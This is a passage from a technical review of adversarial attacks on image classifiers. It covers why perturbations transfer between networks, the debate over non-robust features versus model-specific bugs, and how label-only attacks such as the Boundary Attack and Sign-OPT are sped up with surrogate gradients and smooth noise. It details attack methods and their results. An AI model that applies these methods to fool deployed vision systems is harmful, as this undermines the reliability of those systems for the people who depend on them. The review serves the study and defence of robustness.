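Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two. They then changed two central pixels in every image so that the signs of those pixels differed in 3s and matched in 7s. The quadratic classifier could use this difference, but the linear one could not. Each classifier remained easy to fool, but neither one's perturbations fooled the other, although adding the two perturbations together fooled both.

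The measurements in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi suggest that ordinary attacks on photographs also find perturbations much shorter than those in the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the images needed a perturbation of no more than 0.023% of the typical image length to change a VGG network's label. When the changed image also had to come from the generator, the figure was 0.48%, about 21 times as large. For a Wide ResNet, the ratio was about 30. A search that minimises length isn't restricted to the generator's images, so it will usually stop at a much shorter perturbation that the theorem doesn't cover.

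### Changing how the second model is trained

A defender can try to make a model's boundary face a different way. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a second classifier on images whose blocks have been shuffled. The second classifier's gradients differ from the original's, so it should be harder to fool both with one perturbation.

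Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. They trained networks with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. They then tested each network against a transfer attack built on ten surrogates and a query attack with a budget of 500 queries. Both attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255. The figures below give accuracy, in percent, for single networks:

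| Dataset and learning rate | Clean images | After transfer attack | After query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | 65 | 14 | 30 |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |

A low learning rate made the networks more resistant to transfer attacks and less resistant to query attacks. It also made them less accurate on clean images, especially on ImageNet, but the lower accuracy can't explain why the two kinds of robustness moved in opposite directions. Zimmer and Karame partly avoided this trade-off by tuning the learning rate together with three other settings. They obtained a CIFAR-10 network with 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% after the transfer attack and 30% after the query attack.

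Zimmer and Karame attribute the pattern to smoothness, which they measure by how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. Networks trained at low learning rates were less smooth. Sharper bending, they argue, brings the boundary closer to the input, which helps an attacker who can query the model, but it also turns the model's gradients away from the surrogates' gradients. On CIFAR-10, the median cosine with the gradients of a surrogate trained at a rate of 0.1 was about 0.25 for networks trained at high rates, and it approached zero as the networks' rate fell. In the flat-boundary calculation, a cosine of 0.25 means that a transferred perturbation must be 4 times as long to reach the target's boundary, if both models' boundaries are equally far from the input. A cosine of 0.05 would raise that factor to 20, so the target's boundary could be much closer and still be harder to reach with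 a transferred perturbation.

The evidence for the change in alignment is stronger than the theory about smoothness. Zimmer and Karame give an upper limit on the probability of transfer, made up of two fractions, one for each model. Each fraction has the denominator

ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²

where ℓ is the model's smallest loss on a wrong label, B limits the size of its gradient, S is the highest gradient cosine between the two models, and σ measures how sharply the loss bends. Sharper bending makes the denominator smaller and the limit higher. A less smooth model therefore gets a lower limit only if the gradient cosine falls by enough to compensate, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

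The choice of surrogates also matters, because all ten used default training settings. A target trained at a very low rate therefore differed from them in training as well as smoothness. Surrogates trained at the same low rate might have aligned with it better and produced a stronger attack. The query attack, Square Attack, uses the model's scores, so these results don't directly measure how well a label-only attack would work.

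## Shared features and flaws of a single model

Two networks can classify ordinary images well and still have decision boundaries with very different orientations. This may be because some of the patterns a network learns help predict the label in real data, so other networks learn them too, while other patterns are accidents of a single training run. If so, a perturbation should transfer when it reverses a widely learned pattern but not when it exploits an accidental one.

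Label-only attacks may transfer poorly because their searches tend to end on perturbations that exploit flaws of a single model rather than features that models share. Experiments since 2019 leave little doubt that both kinds of perturbation exist, but it is much less clear which kind a label-only search finds.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

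E[y·f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over real images x. It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. A texture, for example, might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, yet be so faint that a tiny perturbation reverses it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such a texture.

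Their main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the usual way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class on to the next. Use projected gradient descent to push the image towards the target. The perturbation's L2 length is at most 0.5, a typical change of about 2 steps per value on the 8-bit scale.
3. Relabel the changed image with its target class, so that a picture that plainly shows a cat may now carry the label "truck".
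4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

Nearly all the new training images look mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

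The 43.7% figure is more convincing. With random targets, a perturbation can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, which the new network might learn from. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would give each clean image the next class along, which happened for only 16.2% of images. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations using an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on fragile patterns. The new network then gave the correct class for 5.8% of clean images and the next class for 65.5%.

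The experiment also makes up for a weakness in the definition, which allows a robust feature combined with something fragile and useless to count as a "non-robust feature". An attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the results would learn nothing helpful about clean images.

Eric Wallace suggested in a comment on the work that the new network was simply copying the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agree, but point out that a copy built from features that fail on real images would also fail on those images.

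To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. Five architectures is a small sample, but shared features would produce this pattern.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that do not transfer. The method attacks one ResNet-18, f, with the help of ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, which differ from it in their random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, it minimises

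L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σ L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the usual training loss. The first term is small when the attacked network gives the target class. The second is small when the other ten still give the true class. Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the first term, which shows how to make the attacked network more confident in the target class.
2. Compute the ten gradients of the second term and average them. This shows how to keep the other networks confident in the true class.
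3. Add the two results and take a projected gradient step that lowers the total loss.

After ten rounds, Nakkiran tried the finished example on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. Transfer here means that the new network also gives the target class:

| Attack | Fooled the first network | Transferred to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
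| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Both methods had the same perturbation budget, 8/255 in the L∞ tests and 2.5 in the L2 tests, so a tighter limit on perturbation size can't explain the gap between them. It may explain part of the difference between the two norms, because on CIFAR-10 an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 1.74, compared with 2.5 in the L2 tests.

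Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. These are the percentages of clean test images to which the newly trained network gave each class:

| Perturbations in the training set | Correct class | Next class along |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
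| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network also learned almost nothing about clean images from the perturbations that did not transfer. Nakkiran concludes that these perturbations are bugs, meaning flaws in the classifier that do not reflect any pattern in the data.

As well as removing shared patterns, the loss may strengthen others that favour the true class, because its second term rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident in that class. A perturbation could then combine these strengthened patterns with an attack that works only on the first network. That would lower the transfer rate further. It would also push the retrained network towards the next class along, because the strengthened patterns are now paired with the wrong label.

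Nakkiran also built a task in which flaws appear although the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the training data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels. Nakkiran doesn't report whether these perturbations transfer. They might, since two networks that memorise the same wrong labels could have similar flaws.

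Engstrom and colleagues disagree with Nakkiran less than their papers' titles suggest. They reply that they never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that fixing bugs won't be enough, because a bug-free model would still learn fragile patterns that predict the label. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their view, because the examples from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer.

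Nakkiran and Engstrom et al. still disagree about perturbations made by ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran describes the useful patterns in them as leakage from the target class. Engstrom et al. reply that the fragile patterns outweighed the visible content in their own test, by 43.7% to 16.2%, which a slight leak could not have caused. In Nakkiran's L∞ test, however, the visible content outweighed the fragile patterns by 40.4% to 23.7%. The balance evidently depends on the attack's settings, and neither pair of figures establishes how much of a typical perturbation is shared between models.

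### What a search on one model can find

A label-only attacker who queries one model cannot tell a shared direction from a private one, because either can change the label. Suppose that three perpendicular directions matter. Moving a distance s along the first affects both models, moving p along the second affects only model A, and moving q along the third affects only model B. Model A changes its label when 0.6s + 0.8p reaches 1, and model B when 0.6s + 0.8q reaches 1. An attacker who queries only model A has these options, among others:

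| Direction of the perturbation | Length needed to fool A | Model B's total at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at A's boundary | 1 | 0.36 |
| Private direction only | 1.25 | 0 |
| Shared direction only | 1.67 | 1 |

The shared direction alone would fool both models, but it is the longest of the three. A search for the shortest perturbation goes straight to A's boundary and stops there, with B's total at 0.36. The search uses whatever moves the image across A's boundary with the smallest change, whether or not it is a flaw, and in this example that is a mixture of the shared direction and a private one.

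Projected gradient descent also works on one model at a time, yet more than half of Nakkiran's ordinary examples transferred, so using only one model isn't enough to prevent transfer. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 3 who continues straight past A's boundary raises B's total to 1.08 and fools it too. Nakkiran's L2 budget of 2.5 was about 19 times HopSkipJump's median perturbation of 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 ResNet after 20,000 queries. The tests used different networks and goals, but a perturbation that much larger can transfer well even if only a small part of its direction is shared.

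Nakkiran's method needed ten other networks to keep out the shared patterns. It shows that directions private to one model exist and are easy to find for someone looking for them, but not that a label-only search, which lacks that help, ends on them.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, come closer to measuring how often an ordinary attack does this. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with targeted projected gradient descent and trained four more copies from different starting weights. For each successful example, they used a standard distance between probability distributions to measure how far the perturbation shifted the four copies' average output. They divided this by the typical distance between the copies' outputs on clean images of the original and target classes. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it would between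 a real cat and a real dog, for example, and a score near 0 means it barely changed.

| L∞ limit, in 8-bit steps | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Small perturbations often fooled one network and barely affected the others, but large ones hardly ever did. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a flaw usually takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a useful pattern, and that gradient attacks favour useful patterns when the budget is large enough. If that is right, an attack that minimises the perturbation will exploit flaws specific to one model much more often than an attack that uses all of a large budget.

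But low scores at a limit of 1 step might reflect the length of the perturbations rather than their direction. A short perturbation along a shared direction could stop before it reaches the copies' boundaries and so leave their output nearly unchanged. Lengthening the low-scoring perturbations and retesting them on the copies would distinguish between the two explanations.

Crawford and colleagues have some independent evidence that flaws differ in kind. They made examples with Nakkiran's loss, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Only 3.9% of these examples kept the target label and 85.7% returned to the correct one, whereas 95.1% of ordinary examples kept the target label. But this test used a limit of 16 steps, so it doesn't show that the low-scoring examples at a limit of 1 step lose the target label as easily.

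They also estimated how long a perturbation has to be if it relies only on shared patterns. They took the gradients from the four copies but stopped only when the original network changed its label. The average L2 length was 0.38. In the CIFAR-10 tests mentioned above, HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries was about a third of that. The 0.38 estimate is probably too high, because the networks differ and four copies are too few to average away all their own quirks. Still, a label-only search that runs long enough seems to find shorter perturbations than shared patterns alone would allow, so part of what it exploits seems to be specific to the original network.

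When a search stops early, however, its perturbation consists mostly of remnants of the starting image, and these do not reverse any particular pattern.

The experiments by Ilyas, Nakkiran and Crawford and their colleagues all used projected gradient descent, but the relabelling experiment would work just as well with a label-only attack. A researcher could run HopSkipJump on every CIFAR-10 training image, relabel the results under the fixed rule, and train a new network on them. Clean accuracy well above the 2.5% from Nakkiran's examples would show that the search picks up shared patterns. At 20,000 queries for each of 50,000 images, this would take a billion queries, which is a lot of computation but possible on a small network that the researcher owns. The perturbations might also need to be larger, since very small ones could be too faint to learn from.

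### Useful patterns that only one model learns

A perturbation can fail to transfer even if it reverses a real pattern in the data. In Tramèr and colleagues' altered 3s and 7s, the product of the two changed pixels is negative for 3s and positive for 7s. A quadratic classifier can compute that product, but a linear one can only add the pixels with fixed weights, which doesn't help if each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes. Reversing the sign of one pixel therefore fools the quadratic classifier but has no particular effect on the linear one. Neither classifier has a bug in Nakkiran's sense, since each relies on something that predicts the label.

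So transfer depends on whether the second model uses the pattern, not on whether the pattern is genuine. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models that learn from separate halves of the input values. Examples made against one would not fool the other, but the researchers expect that examples made against a model trained on all the values would fool both. Transfer would then depend on which model the attacker starts from.

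They also found a direction that many models share without attacking any of them. On ordinary 3s and 7s, they subtracted the average image of one class from that of the other and moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the wrong class:

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
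| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift reduced every model's performance, though it affected the convolutional network least. The shift typically changes a pixel by about 36 steps and leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some images, so it is much more noticeable than the invisible patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A search for the shortest perturbation would be unlikely to select it.

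Another possibility is that a network's features are useful but the way it stores them makes it vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause is superposition, the overlap that occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If a target feature overlaps slightly with many others, by amounts εᵢ, an attacker can activate each of those others by a small amount δᵢ. The false signal in the target feature is then the sum Σδᵢεᵢ, which can be large even if every term is tiny.

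Toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions were more vulnerable when the features overlapped more, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis also studied a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using an auxiliary network to break its internal activity into separate features. In the last stage, they counted about 351 active features for examples made with projected gradient descent, compared with 126 for clean images. They cannot yet control the overlap in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from overlap.

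Their account explains the relabelling experiment differently. A new network learns from the perturbations because they activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Transfer would then depend on how similarly two networks pack their features, which fits the earlier finding that transfer between toy networks fell as their feature arrangements diverged. A weakness unique to one network could therefore be a side effect of compression rather than an error that more data would correct.

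### Slightly robust networks as first models

If very small perturbations tend to exploit flaws specific to one model, then training a network to resist only those perturbations should make the attacks that still work rely more on patterns shared across models. Two papers by the same team support this prediction.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested how much networks have in common by rebuilding CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they altered an unrelated image until a chosen network's internal features matched those of the original, so that only patterns used by that network could reveal the correct label. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the rebuilt images when the chosen network was another ordinary network, 79.9% when it had been trained to resist perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1/16, and 56.3% when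 that limit was 1. Slight robustness thus seems to favour patterns that other networks also use, while too much robustness discards some of them.

They suspect that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Two networks could each learn a different part of the same dog and classify it equally well. Perturbations made against one network would then look meaningless and often fail to transfer to the other, even though neither had learned anything spurious.

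The team's other paper, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), tested transfer directly on 1,000 ImageNet images. The researchers attacked ResNet-50s with different degrees of adversarial training, using a gradient method designed to transfer, and counted how often a second network gave the attacker's chosen class. All perturbations had the same L∞ limit of 16/255. The column headings give the L2 length that the first network had learned to resist:

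| Second network | 0 (ordinary training) | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Using a slightly robust source network raised the success rate against every network here, and sometimes multiplied it. The perturbations had the same length limit, so the improvement probably comes from their direction. The same effect may explain why STBA transfers better from adversarially trained networks.

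Training the convolutional networks at a strength of 0.1 improved transfer most. That is slightly below the 0.13 used earlier as the minimum distance for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training at this strength removes the very short perturbations that a converged label-only search looks for, which is indirect evidence that such perturbations depend heavily on one network's peculiarities.

CLIP's results suggest that the shared patterns also depend on how a model learns. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only in supervised training, where every image has a class label. CLIP learned from captions instead, and examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never caused it to predict the chosen class. However, architecture may also explain this result, because CLIP and ViT are both transformers, unlike the ResNet-50, and ViT resisted those examples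 nearly as well as CLIP did.

Unlike an attacker who can only query a deployed model, a researcher can choose how to train a network, and could run the same label-only attack on an ordinary network and a slightly robust one. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest also including a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This method cut the share of examples scoring below 0.05 at a limit of 1 step from 51.4% to 9.2%, but left the average length needed to reverse shared patterns at 0.38. If private flaws are a main cause of poor transfer, label-only perturbations found on that network should transfer better than those found on the ordinary one, even after the researcher scales them all to the same length.

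## Guiding the search with other models or smooth noise

Label-only attacks get much faster when prior knowledge guides their choice of trial directions, and each kind of guidance also tests transfer. If a surrogate's gradient shortens the search on the model under attack, the two models must share some useful directions.

A guide that reduces the number of queries needed to fool the first model doesn't necessarily make the finished perturbation work on a second. The guide only changes which candidates the attack tries, and the attack still keeps or rejects each one according to the first model's label. A search that runs long enough should therefore end at much the same places on the first model's boundary with or without a guide. The exception is a guide that rules out part of the input space, because this can change where the search ends.

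### The biased Boundary Attack

The original Boundary Attack draws its sideways moves from Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing Smart*, bias these moves with three kinds of prior knowledge:

1. Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern from computer graphics, replaces the Gaussian noise, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together.
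2. A mask multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original. The attack then makes few changes where the two images already match.
3. A surrogate's gradient pulls the noise towards a direction that should fool the surrogate.

For the third bias, the attack computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the original image. It removes the part that lies along the line to the original, scales the rest to length 1, and mixes it with the random move η, also of length 1:

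η_biased = (1 − w)·η + w·η_surrogate

The weight w sets how strongly the surrogate influences the sideways move, and Brunner and colleagues recommend at most 0.5. At w = 1, the move has no random component and is a step of projected gradient descent on the surrogate.

A surrogate's gradient can be a useful guide even when it is nearly orthogonal to the boundary's normal. In the earlier example, a photograph's perturbation extends 1 unit along the normal and 3 parallel to a flat boundary. With plain noise, about 26% of turns of 0.01 radian succeed. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with the normal and w is 0.5, nearly all should succeed. If the cosine is −0.02, nearly all should fail, and if the surrogate's direction is exactly perpendicular to the useful direction, the success rate drops to about 18%.

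Brunner and colleagues tested the biases in targeted attacks on an Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded once the perturbation's L2 length fell below 25.89, a typical change of about 13 steps per value on the 8-bit scale:

| Biases | Success after 5,000 queries | After 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% |
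| Perlin noise and surrogate | 32% | 60% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

The attack needed a median of 10,826 queries to succeed with Perlin noise alone, 5,485 with the mask added and 5,432 with all three biases.

The surrogate helped least, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a weak one. Projected gradient descent on it fooled the Inception-v3 on only 9% of the images. Where such an attack fails, the biased search only slows down, because its random part still covers other directions. The surrogate can also make the result worse. In one run, which turned a cello into a "black stork", the final distance was 47.36 without any bias and 57.74 with the surrogate alone. Perlin noise and the mask together brought it down to 8.56, and adding the surrogate to them reduced it to 5.90.

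### Better surrogates

An earlier version of *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) used an adversarially trained surrogate with the same architecture. Adding it to Perlin noise raised the targeted success rate after 15,000 queries from 40% to 63%, compared with a rise from 57% to 60% in the later test. Other settings changed between the versions, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, but an effect of adversarial training would fit Springer and colleagues' finding that perturbations made on slightly robust networks transfer better.

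The attack also took second place in the targeted track of a 2018 competition against robust models, which allowed 1,000 queries per image. The median L2 distance was 20.2 for the plain Boundary Attack, 15.1 after adding Perlin noise, and 9.5 after adding surrogate gradients as well. One of the two surrogates used in the competition was also adversarially trained.

A fixed weight gives a bad surrogate as much influence as a good one. Ray searches can avoid this by measuring how the distance to the boundary changes along the surrogate's direction, then weighting that direction accordingly. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, add surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT in this way and derive the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. In the later analysis by Xu and colleagues, the expected squared cosine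 with one surrogate and B random probes is approximately

ρ² + (1 − ρ²)·2B/(πd)

where ρ is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a surrogate with ρ = 0.02 contributes as much as about 95 random probes. With ρ = 0.1, it is worth almost 2,400. This is why surrogates can save many queries even though the gradients of different networks are nearly orthogonal.

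Xu and colleagues ran ARS-OPT with and without surrogates. These are mean L2 distances on the model under attack:

| Model, goal and queries | No surrogate | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | 46.60 | 14.02 | 9.91 |
| Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | 41.91 | 29.26 | 12.73 |
| Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | 7.21 | 5.01 | 3.23 |
| CLIP, untargeted, 10,000 | 24.02 | 11.55 | 8.38 |
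| Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | 12.69 | 13.67 | 12.32 |
| Swin, targeted, 20,000 | 6.96 | 7.29 | 6.90 |

The attack on Inception-v4 used a close relative, Inception-ResNet-v2, as its first surrogate, which cut the distance by 70% after 2,000 queries. For Swin, a transformer, the first surrogate was a ResNet-50, which cut the distance by only 30%. Adding another transformer, ConViT, as a surrogate helped much more. A ResNet-50 also halved the distance for CLIP, although in Springer and colleagues' test, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made CLIP predict the chosen label. Their test was targeted and the surrogate-guided attack was untargeted, but two models can evidently share useful directions even when finished examples seldom transfer between them.

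In the targeted attacks, using one surrogate no longer helped by 20,000 queries. This is clearer with Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues' attack. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a mean targeted distance of 49.84 after 2,000 queries, compared with 65.20 for Sign-OPT without a surrogate. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT was behind, at 19.80 compared with 16.28. The surrogate may have drawn the search towards a poorer local minimum.

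### Low-frequency noise

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, make smooth noise with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. They draw random strengths for the broadest (lowest-frequency) waves, set the others to zero and convert the result back into pixels. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64.

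On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack with this smooth noise needed a median of 1,128 queries to bring the mean squared change below 0.001, down from 4,020. Part of the saving came from keeping the sideways step at a fixed size, which cut the queries per iteration from two to one. The smooth noise itself may have reduced the number of queries by a factor closer to 2 than to 4.

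A second test shows why smooth noise works. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack inside the 2,352-dimensional subspace. It still succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as in the full space. If the boundary were flat, a random subspace of that size would make them 8 times as long. By the same reasoning, the smooth subspace holds about 40% of the squared length of the boundary's normal in under 2% of the dimensions. QEBA uses smooth subspaces to exploit the same property.

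### Customised sampling

The current perturbation and past failures can also guide the search. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, make three main changes to the Boundary Attack's noise:

1. The standard deviation of the noise at each pixel value is proportional to the size of the current perturbation there.
2. After failed attempts, the mean of the noise shifts in the opposite direction to their average. The attack clears this record after each success.
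3. Only the fifth of the values with the largest current changes can move.

The argument for the first change is that such noise shortens the perturbation most on average. This argument doesn't account for whether the shorter perturbation still causes a misclassification, so support for the change has to come from experiments.

Shi and colleagues started their searches from adversarial examples made on another network. For examples transferred from a ResNet-101 to a DenseNet-161, the median L2 distance was 3.06 at the start. After 300 queries, it was 2.98 for the plain Boundary Attack, 2.59 for the biased one and 2.39 for customised sampling. Starting examples made on the DenseNet itself had a median distance of only 0.27. The transferred perturbations were therefore about 11 times as long at the start, and even customised sampling removed only about a quarter of the excess in 300 queries.

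Using past failures helped only a little. On a smaller version of ImageNet, it reduced the median from 0.314 to 0.304, and from 0.293 to 0.269 when the attack also shrank its steps after each success.

### Starting from a transferred direction

A perturbation that fails to transfer can still be a good starting point. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, using surrogates that had learned none of the target networks' classes. In one case, to get the label "mustelids" (the weasel family), they pushed images towards the surrogates' "monkey" class, because the target networks tended to confuse the two.

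They then continued with a random gradient-free attack, which estimates the target's gradient from random probes. This attack saw the model's scores, not just its labels. These are the success rates, averaged over six target networks, with an L∞ limit of 16/255:

| Starting perturbation | 0 queries | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the surrogates' internal features | 24% | 61% | 81% |
| From the surrogates' outputs | 9% | 31% | 55% |
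| None | 0% | 12% | 30% |

The head start explains only part of the advantage. On their own, the feature-based perturbations failed on 76% of the images, but the next 500 queries succeeded on about half of those. Without a transferred start, 500 queries succeeded on only 12% of all images. Many of the failed perturbations must have been partly right, even if they stopped short of the target's boundary or crossed it in the wrong place.

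### Does the finished perturbation transfer better?

The tests of the biased Boundary Attack, low-frequency search, customised sampling and ARS-OPT don't show whether the finished perturbations transfer to other models, because they measured success or distance only on the model under attack. Inkawhich and colleagues measured transfer from the surrogates to the target before any queries, but didn't try the finished examples on another model. The studies that did measure the transfer of finished perturbations ran gradient attacks on surrogates.

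In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted such an attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of dimensions in each case. Low frequencies always worked best, so the benefit doesn't come from the smaller search space alone. Low-frequency perturbations transferred much better than unrestricted ones to defended ImageNet networks, but no better between ordinary networks. The researchers suggest that adversarial training leaves networks exposed to smooth patterns.

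*Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) reports that low-frequency examples transfer better than high-frequency ones. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' result, because an unrestricted attack can use both low and high frequencies. For a label-only attack on an ordinary network, smooth noise has therefore been shown to save queries, but it has not been shown to improve transfer.

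The Boundary Fitting Attack gives more direct evidence about boundaries. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, use a surrogate's gradients near its boundary instead of at the image itself. Each round has three steps:

1. Add strong random noise to the current image, then shrink the noise until the surrogate gives the correct label again. This should leave the point close to the boundary.
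2. Do this 20 times and average the surrogate's gradients at the resulting points.
3. Use the average in an ordinary projected gradient step, with an L∞ limit of 16/255.

The attack never queries the second model. Its average success rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attacks on ordinary convolutional networks and 14.9 points higher on defended ones. The average L∞ distance from the image to an Inception-v4's boundary was 21.2 steps in the direction of the attack's first step and 39.6 in the direction of the surrogate's ordinary gradient.

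Information from one model's boundary can therefore help against another model, but the benefit may come partly from averaging gradients. The cosine similarity between the gradients of an Inception-v3 surrogate and Inception-v4 was 0.016 at the original image, 0.018 with one boundary point and 0.023 with 20. Moving to the boundary accounts for less than a third of the total increase. Averaging 20 gradients at equally noisy points away from the boundary would have separated the two effects.

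These perturbations also had a fixed budget and could go well past the surrogate's boundary. A label-only attacker could imitate the method by estimating the normal to the first model's boundary at several points, averaging the estimates, and moving well past the boundary in the averaged direction. This would take many more queries than estimating one normal, and the perturbation would no longer be the shortest available.
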